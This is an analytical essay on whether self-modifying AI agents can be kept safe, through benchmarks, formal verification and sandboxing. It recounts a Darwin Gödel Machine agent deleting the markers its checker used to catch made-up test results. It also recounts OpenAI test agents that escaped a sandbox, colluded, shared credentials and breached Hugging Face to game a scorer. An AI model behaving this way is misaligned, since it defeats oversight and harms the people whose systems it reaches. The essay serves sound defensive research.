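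Nobody had put harmful material in the training data, but Shao and colleagues note that safety training can be shallow and that later training easily erodes it. They didn't compare these models with ones that people had trained for equally long on harmless data they chose themselves, so the decline may result from further training in general, whoever directs it.

Safety declined more sharply in a simulated customer-service agent that learned from ratings. It behaved safely until about the sixtieth conversation. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. The case shows how a single rewarded mistake can become a habit. Each check of the agent used only ten questions, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

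They also gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good results. One medical agent had learned that reassurance was well received, so it advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote these experiences themselves, so the test measures how models respond to misleading memories but not how often agents would form them in normal use.

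The results for tools are the weakest evidence about self-modification. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second put it in a situation where using that tool carelessly would be dangerous. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The paper's introduction gives a rate of over 76%, but in its table 76% is the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o. The experiment had no comparison with agents that write a new tool for every task, and those might write equally insecure code.

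Shao and colleagues did simulate an attacker. They hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time once the researchers told it to check whether a project was safe. Much of the original failure happened because nobody had asked the model to inspect the code, which any company should require before it installs a stranger's software.

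### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

The systems in these tests mostly changed what they knew or how they worked. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own code. It started with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each round, an agent studied its own failures, chose an improvement and rewrote its scaffold. Versions that could still edit code joined an archive, from which the system picked the next agents to modify.

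After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so that improvements in editing skill could not build on each other, progress soon slowed. The best agent also kept its advantage when run with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of problems against 19.0% for the starting agent.

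The researchers ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and kept a record of each change. They found no sign of malicious behaviour in the resulting agents, but they measured coding skill and did not compare security before and after the changes.

A separate run produced the result that matters most for security. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported using a tool when it had not, for example by writing that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers tested whether the system could modify itself to stop doing this. They had the scaffold write markers in its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checking program lowered the score if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool's output. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

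One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the checking program looked for. The model could still invent test results, but the program could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, in part by deleting claimed results when no tool had run. The researchers report that agents cheated more often when they could read the checking program.

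This is a small, real instance of the failure that Lin and colleagues predict, in which a system disables its own safeguard to get a higher score. It did not require an attacker or any plan to escape control. Following Anderson's old rule that a monitor must be tamper-proof could have prevented it, but the markers were in code that the agent could edit. If software outside the agent had recorded each tool call, removing the markers would not have helped the agent.

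That rule is harder to apply when the system can edit more of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the archive or the procedure for choosing which agents to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the modification procedure. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This leaves less opportunity to test a new version before it acts.

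### The same agent with and without learning

A fair test of self-modification compares two copies of the same agent after letting only one of them learn. *SEABench* (2026) does this with three models and three kinds of change. Each version made 3,435 attempts at tasks designed to bring out unsafe behaviour. The agents that had learned failed 32.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the unchanged agents. In a smaller set of ordinary tasks, learning raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%.

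This is the best evidence so far that self-modification itself can reduce safety. But even the unchanged agents failed three-quarters as often as the ones that had learned. The gap is not necessarily typical, because the tests came from a procedure that searched for problems, and the researchers caution that the cases it found may not be representative.

Two studies from April 2026 support the finding for memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps the model fixed and lets only the memory grow, through harmless web and household tasks. It reports that the agents were then less safe when tested on harmful tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) builds a store of memories like those a misled agent might accumulate, and reports that attacks succeeded far less often once it was removed.

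Learning can also improve safety. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a protective layer that updates its own safety rules as it gains experience. It was safer and more useful than the same layer with its rules frozen. Whether learning makes an agent safer therefore depends largely on what the feedback rewards. The coding agents that became less safe were learning to solve programming problems, and their scores did not reward them for continuing to refuse malicious requests.

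### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing controls would have prevented several of these failures, including the worm and the removal of the markers. They would have helped less with SE-Agent, which drew its notes from ordinary programming work and stayed within its permissions when it wrote them. A sandbox could contain the malicious code that SE-Agent agreed to write, but would not make the agent refuse to write it.

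To find out how much of the danger would remain in a well-secured system, researchers would have to vary learning and ordinary controls separately, using the same agent and the same attacks:

| | Ordinary controls off | Ordinary controls on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning off | Failure rate A | Failure rate B |
| Learning on | Failure rate C | Failure rate D |

C − A is the harm that learning adds when an agent is poorly protected, and D − B is the harm it adds when an agent is well protected. If D − B were close to zero, the people who see AI security as ordinary computer security would be largely right about present systems. If it were as large as C − A, the controls would not be reducing the harm that learning adds. None of the studies described here measured all four cells. Lin and colleagues measured something like C on Hermes and something like D on OpenClaw, which are different programs.

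The controls would include a sandbox, read-only safety settings, logs outside the agent's reach and a scan of every new tool. Requiring a person to approve every change could not be one of them, because the definition of self-modification rules it out.

Two more versions of the agent would help explain a gap between B and D. One would have improvements written by engineers that raise its success at ordinary tasks by the same amount. Agents that complete more tasks may also complete more harmful ones, so this version would show how much of the gap comes from skill alone. The other would be a copy of the learning agent, frozen after it had learned. If the frozen copy were as unsafe as the original, a thorough test before release could catch the problem, as it can with other software. If new failures continued to appear only in the agent that kept learning, a single test would not be enough.

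Such an experiment would need about 500 independent attempts in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference the size of SEABench's at the usual 5% significance level. Attempts by one agent are not independent, because a single bad lesson can affect all of them, as it did with the refunds. Researchers would therefore need many agents that had each learned separately, and would have to keep testing them as they learned. Chen and colleagues add that a score taken when an attack is blocked cannot show whether the attack's cause is still stored in the agent and could act again later.

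## Can a system that rewrites itself be verified in advance?

Tests cover only the version of an agent that researchers examined. A proof could go further, because it can cover every input, and perhaps every later version, before the agent acts. Formal verification tries to prove that a system has a precisely stated property. Russell and colleagues describe the result in this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ.

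For the office assistant, ψ might be "no payroll record leaves the company", and φ might include "the processor carries out its instructions correctly". Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out such proofs for any system that rewrites itself. The theorems they cite are correct but don't support all of their conclusions.

### No checker can judge every program

The theorem that comes up most often is from Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, which proved that no general method can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property. The theorem doesn't apply to trivial properties, which all programs have or none has, or to facts about a program's text, such as its length.

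To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever send out the payroll file. An engineer could take any program M and write a new program that runs M with the network switched off, then sends the payroll file if M finishes. The new program sends the file if and only if M finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

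The theorem rules out a method that works on every program. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". A checker can also reject every program whose safety it cannot determine, though it will then reject some safe ones. The check that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL works this way.

Real computers have finite memory, which changes the problem but doesn't make it easy. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. But a 300-bit input, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. An agent also runs its model in a loop, which may never end unless the designers limit the number of steps.

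Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to assess an arbitrary model. In their simplest design, a judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless reply, so every final output satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. This design is similar to Anderson's reference monitor. Someone still has to write a judge that approves the right outputs.

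In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that Rice's theorem covers all the traits people care about, such as whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether such traits are decidable. Some may therefore be decidable, but this finding does not provide a method for deciding them.

### A program that rewrites itself is also a fixed program

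Rice's theorem also applies to programs that never change, so it cannot be what distinguishes self-modifying programs. A processor's circuits stay the same when a program rewrites itself. They fetch each instruction from memory and carry it out, whether or not the program has just altered it. A self-modifying program can therefore be described as a fixed interpreter working on changing data, some of which are instructions.

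The same is true of an agent. Earlier, the procedure *f* produced the agent's next state and could itself be part of that state. Let *U* be the fixed machinery that reads the current *f* out of the state and runs it:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

*U* never changes, even if the agent rewrites its memory, tools, scaffold and weights. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, note that, in classical theory, fixed code can simulate self-modifying code this way. On a real processor, the fixed version runs with different timing, and reproducing the original timing takes a lot of computation. Morse and Kozsik use that timing difference to detect tampering.

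*Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) translates self-modifying pushdown systems into ordinary ones, whose rules are fixed. Pushdown systems are simple models of programs whose procedures call one another. A self-modifying one has a control state *p*, which marks its place in the program, and a set of rules θ that it can change as it runs. The translation treats each pair (p, θ) as a single control state, so an analyst can use existing methods for ordinary systems. However, the new system may have far more control states. With twenty rules that can each be on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, so the number of control states may grow about a million times.

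Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for a much stronger limit in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper represents self-modification by a function Φ that turns a program *x* into its successor Φ(x). It proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety, which is why Gumbau Mezquita calls the barriers for fixed and changing systems a single obstruction.

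Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if it knows that the present one is. This would mean that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate. The conclusion doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that answers only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that knows the present version is safe can always correctly predict that the next one will be unsafe.

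Some changing systems also stay provably safe. Suppose the assistant keeps learning new phrases, but all its messages pass through a filter that it cannot alter. Its behaviour never settles, yet every version sends only what the filter allows. Engineers prove such things with an invariant, a statement *I* that is true at the start and that no possible step can make false:

I(θ₀), and if I(θ) then I(U(θ, τ, r)) for every τ and r

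If both parts hold, *I* is true of every later version. The proof is harder for a self-modifying system because it has to cover instructions nobody has written yet, so engineers need an invariant that doesn't depend on what those instructions are.

### When commands can change the permissions

Permissions are a promising place to look for an invariant because they are much simpler than programs. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents them as a table with a row for each program and a column for each thing it might use. A command contains no loops or calculations; it checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if so, adds or deletes rights or creates or removes rows and columns.

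In their example, a running program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. Sam lets another program, Joe, execute Code and read Data. With a third program added, here called Ann, the table is:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |
| Ann | none | none |

The administrator wants to know whether Ann could ever read Data without Sam's agreement. Under the commands in the example, Ann cannot, because only a file's owner can give others access to it and no command transfers ownership. But if the administrator adds a command that lets any program pass on its right to read a file, Joe can put "read" in Ann's row without Sam's agreement.

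The answer is easy to find here, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find it for every set of commands and every starting table. They made the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape:

1. Each row stands for one cell of the tape. A right that the row's program holds over itself records the symbol in that cell.
2. Another right marks where the machine is on the tape and what state it is in.
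3. Each command imitates one move of the machine by checking a few rights and changing them. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new row.
4. The machine's final state is also a right, which some program gains exactly when the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine finishes. Even for a single well-chosen set of commands, no algorithm can predict leaks correctly for every possible starting table.

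Harrison and colleagues cautioned that this is no reason to give up on verifying operating systems, because restricted systems can be easier to verify. If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can decide whether a right can leak. Most real systems can't work under this restriction, since creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found that the analysis of how hard this case is had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic (roughly, that only added rights matter). If no command can create anything, an algorithm can also decide whether a right can leak, but the worst cases probably take exponential time.

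The take-grant model allows creation and is still easy to analyse. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In this model, a program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with the "grant" right over another can give the other any right it holds itself. If Ann has "take" over Joe and Joe can read Data, Ann can obtain the right to read Data too. When every party is an active program and all may cooperate, the analyst only has to look for a chain of take and grant rights linking Ann to a program that can already read Data.

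This kind of analysis suits a learning agent because it covers every permitted sequence of commands, whichever ones the model tends to issue, so retraining the model doesn't invalidate it. The designers do have to limit how permissions can change and keep the agent from rewriting the software that enforces those limits. They can then answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, provided they chose rules that make an answer possible.

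### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

There is another obstacle if the agent itself has to verify its successor. Traditional theories of rational action don't cover this case because they treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment, with no need to reason about itself (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

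They considered an agent that acts only on proofs in a formal system *T* and wants to build a better agent that also acts only on proofs in *T*. The first agent cannot work out in advance everything its successor will prove, because if it could, the successor would hardly be an improvement. It therefore needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves will be true. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" in a 2014 report.

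Write □φ for "*T* can prove φ". Löb's theorem applies to any such system that can handle basic arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So *T* can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The argument has five steps:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that means "if *T* can prove *L*, then φ".
2. If *T* can prove *L*, it can also prove that it can prove *L*, and together these give φ. *T* can reproduce this reasoning, so *T* proves □L → □φ.
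3. Suppose that *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then *T* proves □L → φ.
4. This is exactly what *L* means, so *T* has proved *L*, and can therefore prove □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together prove φ.

Let φ be "action *a* is safe". By reading its successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take action *a* only if *T* proves that *a* is safe. To conclude that *a* is safe, the agent needs *T* to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If *T* proved it for every action, *T* would also prove every action safe, including deleting the payroll records.

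The theorem does not show that the successor is unsafe, and a mathematician outside the system may have good reasons to rely on *T*. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. But then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found formal ways around the obstacle, but these have odd side effects. In one, the agent's proof system proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In another, the system includes an unknown number *k* that falls by one with each generation, and proofs about successors hold only while *k* is above zero. The mathematics is consistent, but it is unclear what *k* would represent for a real agent. In 2015, Russell and colleagues were still unsure whether anyone could overcome the problem.

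An ordinary approval gate avoids much of this problem. If each change is examined by a checker that no version of the agent can alter, the agent doesn't have to show that its own proof system is reliable. The agent can also prove narrower facts, such as that all its successor's messages will go through the existing filter, without relying on anything the successor will prove.

### The Gödel machine

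Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed an agent that changes itself only after a proof. His Gödel machine, from 2003, begins with a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its environment, its own code and its utility, a numerical measure of success. The machine works on its problems while the search runs, and switches to a new program only if it proves that:

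expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof search. A switch must also be better than continuing to search, which might find a better program later. This requirement allowed Schmidhuber to prove that each switch is the best choice available, given the axioms.

The guarantee depends on those axioms, and if they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change. For many useful changes, the machine may also be unable to find a proof in a reasonable time. And if the new program will itself act on proofs, the machine may have to reason about how reliable those proofs are, which again raises the problem of Löb's theorem.

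A system can also have high utility without being secure. If the office assistant's utility were emails handled per hour, a valid proof could justify removing its slow safety check. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead of requiring a proof, but its score had a similar problem.

### Proofs that travel with the code

George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, puts the burden of proof on whoever supplies a program. The computer that will run it follows four steps:

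1. Its owner publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the memory assigned to you".
2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The computer works out from the program and the policy exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line, and the program runs only if every line is valid.

The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof is usually no longer valid for it, and if the proof is still valid, the altered program obeys the policy too.

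A self-modifying agent would be the supplier, and the approval gate would be the checker. The office assistant could submit its invoice tool with a proof that the tool reads only the invoice folder and opens no network connection. A proof checker can be far simpler than the system that finds the proofs, because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor.

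However, the gate also refuses safe changes that arrive without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges proof-carrying code as a form of containment, but says that no such method can allow full freedom to change, limit checking time, and give an exact guarantee all at once. A company might accept limits on how a payment tool can change, but it would find this harder for the model's weights, since nobody knows how to prove much about what a large model will do. Russell and colleagues explain that statistical learning theory offers approximate guarantees, but mostly under unrealistic assumptions, such as independent examples from one unchanging source, and even these guarantees require impractically large samples.

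Proof-carrying code also leaves the checker and its description of the machine unproved unless someone verifies them separately. If that description omits a way of opening a network connection, the invoice tool could send out files even with a valid proof.

### Code that changes in ways people can specify

Most older methods for verifying programs assume that the instructions in memory stay fixed. In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published *Certified Self-Modifying Code*, a method that drops this assumption. It builds on Hoare logic, in which an engineer proves statements of the form:

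{P} C {Q}

A proof about a program can take the form "if *P* is true before command *C* runs, then *Q* is true afterwards." Cai, Shao and Vaynberg treated instructions as ordinary data, so a proof can state which instructions are in memory at each point and how the program changes them. They proved the method sound in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and used it to certify realistic examples of self-modifying code that run on standard processors.

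Others have extended this work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an automatic analyser that proves memory safety and has handled several of the 2007 examples. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, verified a compiler that produces machine code while a program runs. The proof models the processor's instruction cache, which can hold an old copy of code the program has just replaced.

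*Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code*, a student project from June 2026, is the newest addition. It supports proofs about programs that alter parts of their own instructions. It verifies a toy program in detail and outlines a proof for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs running software.

This research shows that code can be verified even when it changes. But the engineers could specify exactly what the new code was supposed to do, and nobody has such a specification for a tool that the office assistant invents.

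### A verified kernel around an unverified agent

A company can verify the software that confines the agent instead of the agent itself. The best-known example is seL4, the verified operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues wanted AI systems to run on. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the main proof, which shows that the kernel's code (under 10,000 lines) does what its formal specification requires. The kernel's designers based its permission model on take-grant, so they could work out how far access might spread.

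A program running on the seL4 kernel can rewrite itself any number of times. The kernel still enforces the same limits on what the program can access, and the kernel's proof doesn't depend on the program's instructions. The same would be true of an agent that retrained its model every night, as long as the agent couldn't change the kernel or its settings.

Klein's first proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct, though later work covered the compiler's output on some processors. The kernel also enforces whatever permissions an administrator sets, including unwise ones. If the assistant may read contracts and send email, seL4 will not stop it from emailing a contract to the wrong supplier, because that decision happens inside a program whose internal workings the kernel does not check.

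### Verified agents and cheap proofs

Two papers from 2026 apply proofs to agents that change themselves. In *SEVerA*, Singh (2026) has a language model write agents that call AI models. Each call has a formal contract for its output, and the finished agent must meet its specification on every input. Within those limits, the system searches for agents that do their task well. Singh reports that the specifications also improved the agents' quality by removing bad candidates early.

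For the office assistant, a contract might require the total on an invoice summary to equal the sum of the listed amounts. That would rule out an arithmetic mistake in any version of the assistant, but it would not detect an amount the model had misread.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems. The agent cannot grade its own work, because a problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean, the proof-checking language, accepts the proof again. The system uses those results to choose harder problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this protection when one of its agents removed the markers used to score it. Lean checks the proofs but not whether the agent's rewritten tools are secure.

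AI systems that write proofs could make proof-carrying code practical for agents. Zhou's example agent would need about 520 new certificates a year. If an engineer needed a month to write each proof, the company would need about 43 engineers for that one agent. An AI system could write the proofs instead, and a mistake in a proof would do little harm because the checker would reject it. The AI could also rewrite a tool until it was easy to verify. Rice's theorem would not prevent this, since the system only has to find proofs for the programs it chooses to submit.

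Errors in the checker would matter more, though. An agent that submits thousands of attempts and learns which ones pass might discover a flaw in the checker before it finds a real proof. People would also have to read more specifications. If an AI writes both the proof and the statement it proves, the statement may be weaker than its name suggests. A theorem called "no payroll leak" might cover only files in the payroll folder, so it would still hold if the assistant copied a file elsewhere and sent the copy.

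### Someone has to choose the property

Even a perfect proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the specification, because people have no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. They add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

If the specification in the payroll example defines a payroll record as a file with a certain label, the assistant can type a salary into an ordinary message without violating it. If the specification instead forbids any message that contains a salary, the assistant cannot send an employee their own new contract. A rule about who may learn which salary would come closer to what the company wants, but the monitor would then have to detect a salary even when the assistant describes it as "about twice what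 Joe earns".

Machine-checked proofs can help people examine part of a specification. Morse and Kozsik wrote their threat model in Lean and proved that each of its assumptions is necessary and that together they are enough for security. A reader can see which assumptions the guarantee depends on and which kinds of attacker would break them. Someone who knows the system still has to judge whether those assumptions are true of the actual machine, and may have to do so again whenever the agent gains a new ability.

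## Will the barriers hold when the system inside is a capable attacker?

A company that cannot verify a self-modifying agent can still run it behind a barrier that the agent has no permission to edit. But the barrier is also software, and the agent may find a flaw in it. Most sandboxes have not been formally proven secure, so the company's security depends heavily on how well its sandbox withstands an agent that is good at hacking.

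### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and out of OpenAI's own systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could use a shared service that supplied software packages.

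The isolation failed. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

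Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the events at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through the shared service and that some 700 had joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the groups concluded the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

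OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue. Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July without patching an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks.

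These agents were not self-modifying in the usual sense, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. In some training tasks, models earned rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, which can reinforce that behaviour. A gap in the barrier around a learning system can therefore let one agent out, and training may also pass the behaviour on to later versions. The messages also gave the agents a lasting shared memory that nobody had designed.

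### Poor construction or an attacker too capable to contain

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the failure to violations of three of its five principles. The shared service made unauthorised requests for the agents and nothing blocked them, which violated complete mediation. Runs that should have stayed separate could exchange information, which violated secure information flow. Permission to fetch packages turned into access to the whole internet, which violated least privilege. The researchers conclude that developers need to apply the principles to the entire boundary, including shared services. They don't accept that the incident shows containment is impossible.

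Several security specialists agree. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, says the industry knew this could happen and had not taken basic precautions. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, who thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have done much the same, and that the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes.

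Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation even better. The company reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access open, so Claude had no barrier to defeat.

Others doubt that better construction would be enough. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. One reason, according to Olson in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, is that a sandbox is software, so it can contain bugs, and models are getting better at finding them. In July the agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service, so OpenAI had no patch to install. The danger is older than AI agents. In 2010, Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite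 Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code*, warned that flaws in the standard libraries of sandboxes threatened billions of devices.

Both explanations can be true. The unknown flaws did so much damage because OpenAI relied on one service both to keep the agents offline and to keep their runs apart. The remaining disagreement is about whether a capable agent would also get through a barrier that followed the principles. This incident can't resolve it, because OpenAI's barrier didn't follow them.

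A test from September comes closer. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. According to a reader's comment, one of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows versions from the early 2000s needed. Another comment quotes the tester's results with Firecracker, a smaller system built with security as a main aim. The agent crashed that machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. This is one person's test, but it suggests that the size of the barrier matters a great deal.

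ACM Queue's *Drill Bits* describes an even smaller barrier, a "filter sandbox", in which a program can only read, write and exit. The restriction is so simple that the operating system probably enforces it correctly. It suits jobs such as compressing a file. The office assistant could unpack an attachment inside one, but it could not do its whole job there because it needs access to email and shared folders.

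Theory does not rule out a barrier such as a sandbox that blocks all network connections. The sandbox doesn't need to understand what the agent wants to send, so it need not be as clever as the agent. Filters do have to judge what a text means, and according to Quanta Magazine, cryptographers have shown that a filter protecting a powerful language model always leaves gaps that attackers can exploit.

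### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own lessons support parts of both explanations. It says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Each security goal should have several independent controls. If three controls each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three failed would be:

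0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three relied on the same flawed service, the chance could be as high as 10%. The agents also don't have to beat every control at once. They can get past one, save what they learned and return later, unless someone notices and resets the system. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert helps only if people act on it, and in June they did not stop the test. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

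OpenAI also concluded that it must keep rechecking its guarantees, because several unrelated changes over a few days can combine to open a gap. It is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. About a month after OpenAI published these plans, Green reported that the company had paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had again got past the barrier, reaching an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI caught the agent.

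A barrier is less likely to fail if the model inside attacks it less often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers receive. But a company cannot count on the next version of a learning agent to behave as well.

### Tightening the rules

One argument for barriers is that people can tighten a policy without reopening old holes, but agents can still use any hole that remains open. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to take over the shared service. Blocking them did not reopen any others. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a separate flaw.

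*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attaches two conditions to the argument: the meaning of the policy must stay fixed, and enforcement must be correct and unchanged. Write E(P) for everything that an agent can bring about through the actions that policy *P* permits. If both conditions hold:

P′ ⊆ P implies E(P′) ⊆ E(P)

A self-modifying agent can break the first condition. Suppose the office assistant may send email and run its invoice tool, and an administrator withdraws permission to send email. If the assistant then rewrites the invoice tool to send email, it can still send messages even though its list of permitted actions is shorter, because running the tool now includes sending email. The administrator could prevent this by permitting only the version of the tool with a known hash. The administrator could also block the effect itself by having the operating system refuse outgoing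 connections from every program.

The second condition often fails when a stricter rule needs new code. For example, a company might add a filter that inspects every attachment. The filter has to open the attachments, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a new way in.

Forbidding more actions can also leave people less safe. Willison describes a test of Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which commands the agent may run. The classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Even a strict policy has to permit the actions needed for repair.

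The same idea can limit agents that delegate work. The industry group CoSAI recommends that authority narrow each time one agent passes a task to another. If the office assistant can read invoices but not payroll, no agent it asks for help should be able to read payroll on its behalf. In July, agents instead shared the credentials they had found, and each gained access that OpenAI had never given it.

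### Who gains from finding flaws faster

The agent inside a barrier can search it for flaws, but the people who built the barrier can use AI to do the same. According to the introduction to the ChinaTalk interview, AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it helps them fix bugs in large numbers and monitor networks.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs a fix. The tester reports that the agent in the Firecracker test crashed the machine through flaws that Linux developers have patched. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through a published flaw that the company had not yet patched.

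The company that builds a sandbox does have the advantage of moving first. It can search for flaws before the agent starts work, remove features it doesn't need and delay the launch until the repairs are done. The agent, however, needs only one flaw that the company missed. Suppose a barrier has *N* flaws, the builders find and fix each one with probability *b*, and the agent finds each remaining one with probability *a*. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent finds a way out is:

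1 − (1 − a(1 − b))ᴺ

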